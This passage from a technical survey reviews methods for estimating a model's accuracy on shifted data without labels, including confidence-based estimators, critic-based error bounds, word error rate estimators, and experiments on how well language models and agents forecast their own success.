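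Temperature scaling greatly improved the estimates from average confidence, which were off by 18.13 points on natural ImageNet shifts without it. It did not always help ATC. On synthetic ImageNet shifts, it increased the error of the negative-entropy version from 2.61 to 4.89 points but reduced the error of the highest-probability version from 3.34 to 2.53. A developer without target labels could not have known which version to choose.

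The results on text are relevant to the 2016 request for a single methodology that covers speech, sentiment analysis and vision, although the comparison did not include speech. ATC's estimates were good on product reviews, a task close to sentiment analysis, but average confidence did almost as well, so the reviews were not a demanding test. The online comments were harder for the three estimators based on confidence. Estimates based on disagreement were off by more than 16 points on both datasets.

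Maaz and colleagues later tested ATC on three more text datasets: tweets labelled with emotions, tweets labelled with emojis, and questions to a bank. On the emotion dataset, its estimates missed the true accuracy by an average of about 0.5 to 1.4 points, depending on the number of classes. The researchers used each dataset's own test split, so there was no distribution shift, and the results show how much error comes from sampling alone. For the emoji tweets with two classes, the average miss was 2 points, and resampling the validation set produced misses of up to about 5 points. Differences of a point or two between estimators can therefore be noise when the validation set is small.

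### Scores that also measure the variety of predictions

When the data shifts, a model may start to confidently predict the same few classes for almost every input. Average confidence and ATC do not detect this. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores, some of which also measure *dispersity*, or how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

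The *nuclear norm* performed best overall. To calculate it, the developer puts the model's probabilities in a matrix with one row per input and one column per class, adds up the matrix's singular values, and divides by a constant so that the maximum is 1. With ten classes and many inputs, the score is 1 if every prediction is certain and the classes come up equally often. It is 0.32 if the model always predicts the same class with certainty, although average confidence is still 100%. It is 0.10 if the model gives every class a probability of 10% on every input.

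Deng and colleagues used R² to measure how well a straight line through the scores accounted for the differences in true accuracy between datasets. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 means the line explains none of the differences. Averaged over four groups of image benchmarks, R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm and 0.891 for ATC. The gap was wider for some networks. For ConvNeXt, a recent image classifier, R² on corrupted ImageNet images was 0.967 for the nuclear norm and 0.409 for ATC. ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm on corruptions that imitate three-dimensional effects such as fog and camera focus, with 0.985 against 0.975.

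These figures are not comparable with an average prediction error. A developer needs labelled shifted datasets to convert a nuclear norm into an accuracy, because a norm of 0.7 does not mean 70% accuracy. Deng and colleagues fitted a line relating the score to accuracy on artificially corrupted images and found that real shifted datasets, including sketches, lay close to it. This is encouraging because anyone with labelled source images can make corrupted copies.

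Dispersity is informative only if the classes are about equally common in the target data. Deng and colleagues tested this by making some classes rarer in corrupted ImageNet data. The scores that combine confidence and dispersity stayed reliable when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one, and weakened below that. The two scores based on dispersity alone did poorly throughout. Average confidence and difference of confidence tracked accuracy at every level of imbalance.

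### The radar study

Zang and colleagues apply a similar idea to radar detectors at sea, where waves produce echoes (*clutter*) that change with the weather. They show that average confidence compares a detector's probabilities with its own predicted labels, the labels that fit those probabilities best. It therefore tends to underestimate the error. Their method, *probabilistic optimal transport* (POT), instead compares the probabilities with the label frequencies in the training data.

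Suppose half of the training echoes were targets. In rough seas, a detector classifies 90 of 100 echoes as clutter and 10 as targets, with 98% confidence each time. Average confidence estimates an error of 2%. POT matches the 100 outputs to 50 clutter labels and 50 target labels so that the average difference between probability and label is as small as possible. For 60 outputs the difference is 0.02, but the other 40 are "clutter" outputs matched to target labels, with a difference of 0.98 each. The average difference is 0.404, so POT estimates an error of about 40%.

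If half of the new echoes are targets, the detector has missed at least 40 of them, so its error is at least 40%. This lower bound can show that a detector is failing, but not that it is accurate. If only 10 of the echoes are targets, the detector may be making no mistakes, but POT still estimates an error of 40%. Zang and colleagues assume that the class frequencies do not change, so under the label shift described in earlier sections, their method would attribute the change in frequencies to mistakes.

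A second version, TPOT, counts the matches whose cost is above a threshold, which the developer sets on validation data as in ATC. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on one recording session, and tested each on the other 70 sessions. They grouped the results by true error and gave each group equal weight, so the many easy sessions did not dominate the average.

| Number of classes | Average confidence | ATC | POT | TPOT |
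|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.17 | 27.09 | 3.76 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 38.28 | 31.41 | 9.51 | 6.20 |

The improvement over ATC is very large, and the recordings contain real changes in the sea. But all 71 sessions came from a single radar on the Chinese coast over about three days, and the researchers simulated one of the target types. The study does not test changes in the mix of targets, which might occur when a fishing fleet returns to port.

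### An evaluator for models it has not seen

The estimators described so far need new calibration for every classifier. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a network, MetaEvaluator, to estimate the accuracy of models it had not seen on datasets it had not seen. It extends the regression approach by training on many models as well as many shifts.

They generated about 3.4 million examples of translating questions into database queries and 2.5 million images, and drew 30,000 shifted datasets from them. For each reference model and dataset, MetaEvaluator received three measures of the distance between the model's outputs on its training data and on the new data. It learned to predict accuracy from these distances and a short list of numbers specific to each model. For a new model, only this list has to be adjusted, which takes a few steps on labelled datasets,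 none of them from the target.

| Estimator | Database queries | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 17.72 | 17.49 |
| Average over the most similar labelled datasets | 9.74 | 9.74 |
| MetaEvaluator | 3.66 | 3.76 |

The second row of the table is the fairer comparison, because that method also uses labelled shifts and the same distances. MetaEvaluator's average miss is still well under half of that method's. It also missed by only 4.71 points on average for five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, when it had access to just their text outputs.

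The accuracy of the method's predictions depends on how well its training covers the new case. The predictions were off by an average of 3.06 points when at least three quarters of the test architectures were among the reference models, and by 7.47 points when fewer than a quarter were. Reducing the coverage of the generated data to a quarter or less raised the average error to 6.84 points.

Pham and colleagues also aimed to produce prediction intervals, which would contain the true accuracy with a chosen probability. However, they do not explain how to calculate the width of these intervals or test how often they contain the true accuracy. Figures such as 3.66 ± 0.80 in their results are confidence intervals for the average error in predicted accuracy, and do not limit the error on any one dataset.

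A developer could build a prediction interval by recording MetaEvaluator's errors on many held-out labelled shifts and choosing a margin that covers 95% of them. This applies the reasoning of conformal prediction to whole datasets instead of single inputs. The interval would be valid for a new shift if it were exchangeable with the held-out ones, but nothing guarantees this for a new hospital scanner or a database unlike any in the collection. The rise from 3.06 to 7.47 points shows how far the margin could fall short when the new case is less familiar.

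### Word error rates without transcripts

Amodei and colleagues proposed their first experiment for speech. The usual measure there is the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Researchers have built estimators that predict this rate without a transcript of the new recordings.

*Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output* (2020) describes a network that predicts the word error rate for each sentence from features of the audio and the outputs of two recognisers, one for words and one for speech sounds. The researchers combined these predictions to estimate the rate for a whole test set. They also built a version that needs no access to the recogniser whose errors it estimates. They tested their method on only one language.

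Word error rate estimators tend to work only for the recogniser and the kind of speech they were trained on. Park, Chen and Hain (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*, trained an estimator on simulated recognition errors so that it would work with any recogniser. On two collections of telephone conversations from outside its training domain, its root-mean-square error was 17.58% lower than that of the baseline estimators. This is good evidence that simulation helps on new kinds of speech, but a relative reduction doesn't show how large the remaining error is.

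*ReFESS-QI* (2025) tests a harder case, estimating the error rate on speech that software has separated from a mixture of voices. Its estimates were off by 17 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.775 with the true rates. The estimator also beat its baseline on a dataset of new recordings.

An estimator that is off by an average of 17 points on single recordings can still give a good estimate for a whole dataset. If its errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, averaging over 1,000 recordings would reduce the typical error to less than a point. But if a noisy room makes the estimate for every recording too optimistic, averaging does not remove that bias.

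Other work scores individual transcripts to improve recognition. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Read What You Hear*, use a speech synthesis model to calculate how likely the recorded sound is if the transcript is correct. Choosing transcripts with this score reduced recognition errors by up to 20% in relative terms, with particularly strong gains in noise. *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation* (2026) uses predicted word error rates to choose recordings for adapting a recogniser to an accent. Both scores could contribute to an estimate of accuracy on a whole dataset, but the researchers did not design them for that.

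The closest match to the accented-speech part of the 2016 proposal is an experiment in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). The researchers applied a recogniser trained on American English, without adjustment, to Yoruba-accented English and tried to estimate its word error rate there. Their approach belongs to a family of methods that correct predictions with a small labelled sample, so it still needs some transcripts.

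Researchers have therefore carried out parts of the 2016 experiment. They can estimate word error rates without transcripts and without changing the recogniser, so performance on the original data does not suffer, as required. They have tested some of these estimators on unfamiliar speech, but none of these studies provides an error bound for noisy and accented speech, or uses one method for speech, text and images.

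### What a low average miss can hide

An estimator's average miss over many datasets can be small even if it fails on the ones that matter most. Suppose 90 of 100 datasets have a true error below 10%, and the estimator misses by 2 percentage points on each. The other 10 have a true error above 50%, and it misses by 40 points on each. The average miss is 5.8 points. If the two groups have equal weight, as in the radar study, the average is 21 points.

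In the radar results, the misses of ATC and the other confidence-based estimators grew with the true error, and most of the large ones were underestimates. Rosenfeld and Garg had found the same for earlier estimators on other benchmarks. The absolute size of a miss also doesn't show whether the estimate was too high or too low. Estimating an error of 30% when the truth is 10% may lead an operator to run an unnecessary check, while the reverse leaves a failing system in use.

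The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of estimator. ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.80 points on natural ImageNet shifts, about 17.5 on Pham and colleagues' images and 27.09 on the two-class radar data. The radar figure gives extra weight to sessions with high error. Even so, a developer who saw only the ImageNet result would expect far too much of the method on other data.

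Benchmarks also contain fewer independent tests than they appear to. The standard set of corrupted ImageNet images contains 95 versions of the same photographs, made by applying 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. An estimator that is accurate on mildly blurred images will probably be accurate on slightly blurrier ones, so 95 good estimates are much weaker evidence than good estimates on 95 unrelated shifts.

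Researchers also need labels to score an estimator, so they tend to test it on shifts that don't change the labels. For example, adding noise to photographs of cats changes neither their labels nor the overall share of cats. Such tests favour estimators that rely on stable labels or class frequencies. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that most work on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about where a change originates.

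Adding a safety margin to a point estimate of error may not give a reliable bound, because the margin needed depends on the kind of shift. Adding five points to ATC's estimated error would look generous on natural ImageNet shifts, but on Nonliving-26 with unseen subgroups, ATC's estimates are off by more than 15 points on average.

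## Benchmark experiments: error bounds from a disagreeing critic

Rosenfeld and Garg calculate a safety margin for each classifier and target, rather than adding a fixed margin to an estimate. They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the first on the source and disagree with it on the target. Its disagreements show how high the target error could plausibly be.

### From disagreement to a bound

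The *disagreement discrepancy* between two classifiers is the share of target inputs on which they disagree minus the share of source inputs on which they disagree. An error is a disagreement with the true label. If we treat the true labels as the answers of a perfect classifier y*, then for any classifier h,

target error of h = source error of h + discrepancy between h and y*.

This is true by definition, but without target labels nobody can measure the last term. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic whose discrepancy with h is as large as they can make it. They assume that h's discrepancy with y* is no larger than its discrepancy with this critic.

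Suppose the developer evaluates both classifiers on m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs that neither classifier saw in training. If the assumption holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ observed source error + observed discrepancy of the critic + √( (m + 4n) ln(1/δ) / (2mn) ).

The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and covers unlucky samples.

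Suppose a classifier has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of source inputs and 35% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 31 points. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and 99% confidence, the sample term is 3.4 points, so the bound is about 44%. The sample term can dominate the bound when the target sample is small. For 68 target inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in the 2023 experiments, it is at least 18 points.

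The theorem does not test the assumption. In the earlier two-input example, the source error is 20%, and the best critic disagrees with the classifier only on b, which makes up 40% of the source and 58% of the target. Leaving aside the sample term, the bound is therefore 20% + (58% − 40%) = 38%. The bound holds under covariate shift (17.75% error) or label shift (26%), but fails if the classifier is always wrong on the target. The unlabelled data, and therefore the critic, are the same in all three cases. The classical bound covered the third case through its unknown term λ, which the new assumption replaces.

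Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to linear functions of either the *features* that the network computes or its *logits*, the raw scores it gives each class. They assume only that some linear critic makes the classifier look at least as bad as the true labels do, so the true labels do not have to follow a linear rule. They consider this assumption plausible because earlier experiments found that linear classifiers on such features can perform well even under large shifts.

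### Why a weak critic is dangerous

The bound depends on which critic training finds. Suppose a better critic in the worked example would disagree on 55% of the target data and still only 4% of the source data. The bound would then be 64% instead of 44%. If the true error is 50%, only the 64% bound is valid, but a developer without target labels would see only that the 44% bound is tighter. The HΔH-divergence has the same problem, because an incomplete search underestimates it.

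The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot maximise it directly. Developers therefore train the critic on a smooth substitute, a *surrogate loss*. On source inputs, Rosenfeld and Garg use the standard cross-entropy loss, which rewards the critic for giving a high probability to the classifier's answer. On target inputs, they use a new loss,

log(1 + exp(s − a)),

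where s is the critic's score for the classifier's answer and a is its average score for the other labels.

Rosenfeld and Garg compared this loss with two earlier ones. On held-out data, the average discrepancy was 33.2 points with their loss, 32.2 with a loss from a method called D-BAT, and 16.9 with negative cross-entropy. So the choice of loss alone could lower the average bound by about 16 points. On the training data, their critics averaged a discrepancy of 83.3 points. Using that figure would make most bounds nearly vacuous, so the developer has to measure the discrepancy on held-out data. They also trained each critic several times, with different starting points and settings, and kept the one with the largest held-out discrepancy.

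### The 2023 experiments

They tested the method on 11 image datasets covering everyday objects, satellite photographs and tumour slides. The shifts included new subgroups, other hospitals, later years, added noise and changes from photographs to sketches. Some classifiers learned only from source data, while others also learned from unlabelled target images using one of four adaptation methods.

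Two of these methods, DANN and CDAN, are *domain-adversarial*, meaning they train the network to compute features that do not reveal whether an image comes from the source or the target. The table lists them separately and gives average misses in percentage points. The critic bounds were supposed to have a violation rate of at most 1%.

| Method | Violation rate, other training | Average miss | Violation rate, domain-adversarial | Average miss |
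|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.0% | 10.9 | 96.7% | 10.9 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 71.1% | 6.7 | 86.7% | 8.5 |
| Critic on features | 0% | 28.1 | 0% | 19.2 |
| Critic on logits | 1.1% | 14.9 | 25.0% | 9.5 |
| Critic on logits, no sample term | 24.4% | 8.9 | 56.7% | 6.4 |

The two point estimators are not meant to be bounds, but their violation rates were well above the 50% expected of an estimator that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Without domain-adversarial training, the critic on logits had a violation rate only slightly above the 1% its guarantee allows, and its average miss was about half that of the critic on features. This reliability came with an average miss more than twice that of ATC.

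The violation rate of 1.1% comes from one violation in 90 combinations of shift and model. In that case, the error exceeded the bound by 0.1 points. With 95% confidence, one failure in 90 independent trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. The evidence here is weaker because several of the models shared a target dataset, so the trials were not independent.

Rosenfeld and Garg also tested whether point estimators could match the critic if a margin was added to their estimates. They set the margin to cover a given share of the shifts in all but one dataset, tested it on the remaining dataset, and repeated this for each dataset. With a margin meant to cover 95% of shifts, ATC had a violation rate of 5.6% and an average miss of 15.0 points, the same average miss as the critic on logits. But when it failed, it underestimated the error by 8.8 points on average. With a margin meant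 to cover 99%, its violation rate fell to 2.2%, but its average miss rose to 30.9 points. A fixed margin was therefore a reasonable alternative for someone who could accept occasional large failures, but a poor one for someone who needed 99% reliability.

The failures on domain-adversarial features occur because domain-adversarial training removes information that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs. A critic that agrees with the classifier on the source and disagrees on the target can also tell the two distributions apart. For example, a critic with a discrepancy of 31 points distinguishes equal numbers of source and target inputs with an accuracy of 65.5%. Removing the information needed to do this lowers the critic's discrepancy, even if the classifier is still wrong on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg identified this weakness from the theory, and the critic on logits then had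 a violation rate of 25% on these features. The critic on all the features had no violations, with an average miss of 19.2 points.

Restricting the critic further also made the bounds tighter but less reliable. As Rosenfeld and Garg removed more information from the features, many bounds eventually became false. They noticed that overly restricted critics took longer to learn to agree with the classifier on the source, and used this to create a score that needs no target labels. Loosening the cut-off on this score reduced the average miss from about 15 points to 10, but raised the violation rate from 1% to 27%. Users can choose this tradeoff, but the resulting estimate no longer has the original guarantee.

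### Ignoring disagreement where the distributions overlap

Source and target distributions often overlap, and training then rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing with the classifier on the shared inputs. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that this makes training unstable and produces needlessly pessimistic critics. They train a third classifier to estimate the probability that an input comes from the target, then multiply each target input's disagreement loss by that probability. Training then pushes the critic less toward disagreement on target inputs that also look like source data.

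Their theorem has the same form as the 2023 one but counts the critic's discrepancy only outside the overlap. It assumes that inside the overlap, the classifier's mistakes make up no larger a share of the target than of the source, and that outside it, the true labels' discrepancy is no larger than the critic's.

They tested it on 4,000 artificial datasets, most of the 2023 image datasets, and an additional dataset of online comments. On the artificial data, the bound improved most when the distributions overlapped heavily. The next table shows their main results, with a promised violation rate of 1%.

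| Bound | Violation rate, other training | Average miss | Violation rate, domain-adversarial | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 version, features | 0% | 28.4 | 0% | 18.9 |
| Overlap-aware, features | 1.1% | 25.4 | 6.7% | 16.6 |
| 2023 version, logits | 1.1% | 15.3 | 25.0% | 8.8 |
| Overlap-aware, logits | 6.6% | 11.9 | 26.7% | 7.4 |

On logits without domain-adversarial training, the average miss fell by 3.4 points, but the violation rate rose to more than six times what the method's 99% guarantee allows. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap. The violations were fairly small, averaging 2.9 points, so the result is still useful as a cautious estimate.

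The overlap assumption can fail even under covariate shift. In the earlier command recogniser example, noisy recordings make up 5% of the source data and 80% of the factory-floor data. If we treat every recording as either clean or noisy, both kinds occur in both distributions, so a broad definition of overlap includes everything. The overlap-aware bound is then 8% plus the sample term, while the true error is 38%. The 2023 bound would be 83% plus the sample term, because a critic could disagree on every noisy recording. Mishra and Liu's practical method is less extreme than the broad definition, because with equal sample sizes a noisy recording has a 94% probability of coming from the factory, and its disagreement loss would keep nearly all its weight.

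### The flaw in the training loss

A surrogate loss is *Bayes consistent* if a critic that minimises it is guaranteed to maximise the true discrepancy, given unlimited data and a critic of unlimited flexibility. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that the 2023 surrogate is not consistent when there are more than two classes. They reached the same conclusion about Mishra and Liu's surrogate and the one in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*.

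The proof is done input by input. For each input, let r be its probability in the source divided by its probability in the target. If r is below 1, disagreeing on that input adds more to the target disagreement than to the source disagreement, so a critic that maximises the discrepancy should disagree on it.

Suppose there are K classes and the critic is undecided, with the same score for every label. Cross-entropy pushes the score for the classifier's answer up with a strength of r(K − 1)/K. The 2023 disagreement loss pushes it down with a strength of ½, however many classes there are. These forces balance at

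r = K / (2K − 2).

With two classes this is 1, the correct value. With ten classes it is 0.56, so the critic disagrees only on inputs more than 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source. If inputs just below that ratio make up 20% of the source and 35% of the target, the critic agrees on all of them and its discrepancy is 15 points too low. For the surrogate from the harmful-shift test, the balance point is 1/(K − 1), so with ten classes it disagrees only on inputs more than nine times as common in the target as in the source.

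The flaw affects only inputs that occur in both distributions. Mishra and Liu thought that critics disagreed too much on these inputs, whereas Marchant and colleagues show that the loss can make critics disagree too little to reach the maximum discrepancy. Mishra and Liu add an assumption to justify a less pessimistic critic, while Marchant and colleagues keep the original assumption, which is safest when the discrepancy is as large as possible.

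Marchant and colleagues propose replacing the disagreement loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's answer. Paired with cross-entropy, this loss pushes p below 50% exactly when r is below 1. They present this as a proof of consistency for any number of classes, but the argument has a gap because, with three or more classes, p can be below 50% and still be the highest probability. Suppose there are three classes and an input is 1.25 times as common in the target, so r is 0.8. The loss is lowest when p is 44%, however the critic divides the other 56%. If one other label gets 50%, the critic disagrees, as it should, but if both get 28%, it still gives the classifier's answer.

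The proof treats any p below 50% as a disagreement, which is correct only with two classes. A developer could fix this by making the critic output its best other label whenever p is below 50%. The error doesn't affect the result that the earlier losses are inconsistent, but only experiments support the new loss as published.

### The 2025 replication

Marchant and colleagues used the original code to rerun the 2023 experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model. The new loss produced the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. This is strong evidence that many of the earlier critics could have been stronger, although those critics were linear and the theory concerns critics of unlimited flexibility.

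They also compared the promised violation rate, δ, with the observed one. The new loss brought the two closer at most levels, but when δ was small, both losses led to more violations than promised. In the 2023 experiments, the observed rate stayed at or below the promised rate, but that comparison left out models trained with domain-adversarial training. The 130 combinations include such models, which may explain some of the excess.

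A small δ guards against an unlucky sample, but it offers little protection if the assumption is false because the critic is too weak. In the worked example, raising the requested reliability from 99% to 99.9% (reducing δ from 1% to 0.1%) increases the sample term only from 3.4 to 4.2 points. If the true labels are 10 points worse for the classifier than the critic is, the bound will still usually fail.

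A separate experiment on five-class heart disease data suggests that the new loss also helps detect harmful shifts. With only ten target patients, the loss raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.821 to 0.908. This area is the chance that the detection test gives a harmfully shifted sample a higher score than an unshifted one.

### Adversarially chosen target data

The 2023 argument depends partly on nobody choosing the target data to defeat the classifier. Marchant and colleagues tested models trained only on source data without that condition, using eight of the datasets. They made small changes to target images and repeatedly adjusted those changes to widen the gap between the true error and the bound. They changed none, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the images and compared three losses.

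Of the three losses, the new one gave the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases with no altered images and in every case when half were altered. This makes it the best of them for data an adversary may have influenced. But the largest of the three discrepancies can still be smaller than the true labels' discrepancy, and Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarial experiments show the assumption can fail.

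### What "almost provable" means

Rosenfeld and Garg call their bounds "almost provable" because the proof is complete except for the assumption that the true labels' discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. They point out that, apart from the sample terms, this is the same as assuming that the bound holds. The theorem is useful in practice because it replaces a question about an unknown error rate with one about how complicated the true labels are, which someone who knows the data may be able to judge.

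Target labels can sometimes confirm the assumption afterwards. In the worked example, the bound without its sample term is 41%. If the developer later labels the 10,000 target inputs and finds an error below 36.7%, they can conclude with 99% confidence that the assumption held. An error slightly above 36.7% would leave the question open. Rosenfeld and Garg ran this check at a much stricter confidence level on shifts with at least 500 test images, excluding domain-adversarial training. It confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of these shifts using features and 25.7% using logits, which give the tighter bound. The check did not show that the assumption failed on the remaining shifts.

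They also wrote in 2023 that the bound held "effectively 100% of the time". The later results do not support this at small promised violation rates, though it still fairly describes the looser version that uses all the features. The three papers share most of their image datasets, so the later two add little evidence about other kinds of data. The only text data are the online comments used by Mishra and Liu, and none of the experiments uses speech. Extending the method to language models, whose answers do not come from a fixed list of classes, is left for future work.

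A critic bound still protects a developer who has a new image classifier and no target labels better than a point estimate does. The safest approach is to use all the features, train several critics with the corrected loss and keep the largest held-out discrepancy. If target labels become available, the developer can use the formula for the case without shift, which needs no critic. With 10,000 labelled target examples and an observed error of 30%, this formula gives a bound of 31.5% at 99% confidence.

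## Experiments on language models that predict their own success

A critic bound requires both a classifier with a fixed list of answers and a labelled sample of its source data. Large language models write free text, and outsiders usually cannot inspect their training data. Most researchers have therefore obtained a forecast of whether a model will succeed at a task, let the model try, and compared the forecast with the result.

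### What counts as new to a language model

It is much harder to tell whether a question is new to a language model than whether images come from a new hospital scanner. A maths problem may appear in the training data word for word, in translation or with different numbers, and developers rarely disclose enough for anyone to check. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, warn that a model may succeed at a task because it has memorised the answer. They therefore have another language model rate how unusual each question is, from common to unique. The rating is an educated guess, since the second model cannot search the training data either.

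Experimenters approximate new kinds of data in several ways. They can switch to a different type of task, such as arithmetic after trivia, or to harder problems of the same type. They can use questions written after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers, though the kinds of question may still be familiar. They can also move to longer tasks, such as repairing a large program after writing a single function.

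In many of these experiments, the tasks are new only to the forecaster. It is fitted to the model's successes and failures on one set of tasks, the source distribution, and tested on another set, the target. This split makes the experiment well defined, but the language model may have been trained on both sets, which can make forecasting look easier than it is. If a model has memorised much of two public benchmarks, it will do well on both, and a forecaster fitted to the first will seem to generalise to the second. Memorisation would not help the forecaster in this way on problems that were new to the model.

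### Three ways to obtain a forecast

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed (*verbal confidence*). This requires no past results or access to the model's internals. But the forecast is also an output of the model, so whatever makes the model's answers unreliable may also affect the forecast.

A second way is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, or to add an extra output to the model itself. Both learn from questions where the developer already knows whether the model was right, and both require access to the model's weights or activations.

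The third way is to train a separate model, called an *assessor*, on a record of the language model's successes and failures. The assessor can make its forecast from the question alone. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, does not allow them to use the language model's answers. One reason is that a persuasive wrong answer could mislead the assessor. Another is that working from the question alone saves computation, because the assessor can reject a hopeless task before anyone runs the model on it.

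All three produce a probability of success for each task. Researchers check the calibration of these probabilities and use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well the probabilities separate successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a solved task received a higher probability than a failed one, so random guessing scores 0.5. *Overconfidence* here means the average predicted probability minus the actual success rate.

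The earlier classifier that gave every answer 92% confidence had perfect calibration, but its AUROC would be 0.5. A model can also have a perfect AUROC and poor calibration. Suppose a model solves 35% of its tasks, and gives 90% confidence to each task it goes on to solve and 80% to each one it fails. Its AUROC is 1, but it is overconfident by 48.5 percentage points on average.

### The 2022 experiments

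*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the standard early study, from Anthropic, tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters on two kinds of forecast.

For the first, which they called P(True), the model wrote an answer, was given it back as a proposed answer, and estimated the probability that it was true. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, story completion and writing code. Larger models were better at this, and their probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. Calibration was worse without examples, and adding more mainly improved calibration rather than the separation of right from wrong answers. The examples came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the model had a few labelled examples from the target. The good calibration is therefore weak evidence about a target with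 no labels.

The model made the second forecast, P(IK), before giving any answer (IK stands for "I know"). Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict how often the model's sampled answers to a question would be correct. When they trained this output only on trivia questions, it could still separate the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't in arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Its calibration transferred much less well, and its probabilities on the new tasks were often wrong, mostly because they were too low. Anyone who used their average to estimate the model's error would usually have overestimated it, which is safer than underestimating it.

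It is also unclear how much of this was self-knowledge, because the extra output could have learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones this model gets wrong. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability that were trained on different data. Each was better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so some of the signal was specific to the model, but the effect was small. A forecast that mostly reflects general difficulty will fail on questions that look easy but that this model gets wrong.

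*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a newer model, Qwen-14B. The researchers trained its P(IK) classifier only on ARC, a set of science questions, and applied it to five other datasets, including math word problems. They found "a degree of generalization" across tasks and difficulty levels, which is close to the 2022 conclusion.

### Forecasts before starting a task

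Coding tasks suit newer experiments because automatic tests can check whether a solution works. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the GPT, Llama and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks in a single attempt. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake.

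Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable models were not generally better forecasters, except in the Claude family, where they were steadily less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROC. Barkan and colleagues had to turn off extended reasoning for this experiment, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast. The results may therefore not apply to the same models as people normally use them.

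A second experiment tested whether experience of failure would correct the forecasts. Each model received nine tasks in a row, chosen so that on average it could solve half of them. It learned the result of every task it attempted, and these results stayed in its context. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, became less overconfident. But at the ninth task every model's average forecast was still above 50%, so none had fully corrected its bias.

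### Forecasts during and after a task

*Agents* are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, so researchers can ask them for forecasts at several points. We might expect the later forecasts to be better, because the agent has seen more of the problem by then.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose repairs to real software change an average of 107 lines across four files. One agent attempted each repair, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. In one version, the second agent gave its estimate before the attempt and could read only the problem description and the existing code. In another, it gave its estimate afterwards and could also read the proposed repair, but could not run tests. In a third, it was prompted to look for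 bugs before estimating.

The table shows overconfidence in percentage points, followed by the AUROC.

| Model | Actual success rate | Before the attempt | After the attempt | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 (0.62) | +39 (0.58) | +26 (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 (0.53) | +55 (0.51) | +40 (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 (0.64) | +34 (0.55) | +20 (0.64) |

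All nine sets of forecasts were much too optimistic. Gemini's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, so someone who accepted every repair with a forecast that high would have accepted most of the broken ones. By contrast, only 11% of the forecasts for solved tasks were below 30%.

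Seeing the finished repair did not help the models tell good repairs from bad. AUROC was lower after the attempt than before it for all three models, though the differences are well within the uncertainty. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent first put its chance of success at 45% because the repair depended on a technical name it could not look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a neat solution, but the repair failed.

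Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts but did not necessarily make them more informative. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 points on failed ones, so the prompt simply made the model less optimistic about everything. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the calibration error to 1 point by refitting the model's original forecasts to the known results, whereas the error with the bug-hunting prompt was 30 points. The refitted forecasts stay this well calibrated only if the success rate stays the same. With an AUROC of 0.58, they must lie fairly close to 35% for most tasks, and they would stay there on a harder set where the model solved only 10%.

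The bug-hunting prompt lowered the other two models' forecasts more on failed tasks than on solved ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. That would be a real improvement, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

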